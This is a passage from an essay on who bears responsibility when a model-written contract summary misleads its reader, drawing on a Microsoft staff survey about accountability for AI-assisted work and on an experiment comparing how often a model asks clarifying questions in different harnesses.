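Suppose a manager asks an employee for a contract summary without saying that it is for a new colleague. The employee passes the request to a model and forwards the result, a summary written for the board. The new colleague then misses a delivery date that the summary left out, even though the employee and the model both did roughly what they were asked.

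Choudhuri and colleagues asked staff at Microsoft what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work they receive. The survey had 1,534 respondents, of whom about 990 seem to have answered this question. Of these, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work first, 21.8% said the sender should understand it well enough to answer for it, and 18.9% objected to senders who save their own time by making more work for the reader. Respondents also explained why they wanted less ownership of results from AI than from people. In 59% of the explanations, they said accountability had to stay with humans.

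By these standards, the employee is accountable. But reading and verifying the summary might not have revealed the problem, since every sentence in it could be true. Fewer respondents said that the sender must fit the work to its project and audience, but that view fits this case better. The employee didn't know the audience but could have asked the manager in one line.

The manager shares the responsibility because they knew the purpose and left it out. One person whom Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed wanted people who assign work to say how much thought it deserves. The same reasoning applies to saying what the work is for, which usually takes only a few seconds for someone who knows. It seems fair to divide the responsibility according to who knew the purpose and who could easily have found it out.

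A stated assumption changes that division. If the draft begins with "This summary is for the board," the employee can correct the assumption and is more clearly at fault for passing it on uncorrected. An employee who forwards the draft unread is still at fault. Some respondents similarly thought that a sender who adds "please verify" hands their own duty to the reader without doing any of the work.

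A model can't compensate the new colleague or lose its job, but the companies that build models and harnesses make choices that affect the outcome. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Users may not know that their tool makes questions less likely. A developer who suppresses questions without making the model state its assumptions instead therefore bears some responsibility for the model's guesses.

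Employers also bear some responsibility for these mistakes. One Microsoft respondent admitted to putting everything into an AI tool because the company had told staff to. If employees have to use AI and have no time to ask what each piece of work is for, blaming whoever sent the summary will not prevent the next mistake.

These are the opinions of staff at one company that sells AI tools, and they concern good manners between colleagues. The law, a contract or a profession's rules may divide the responsibility differently, especially where someone has to sign the work.

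The case is different again if nobody has decided on a purpose. The director with the warehouse dashboard hadn't decided who would use it, so there was nothing to withhold from the people who built it. They could still have asked, but only the director could have made that decision.
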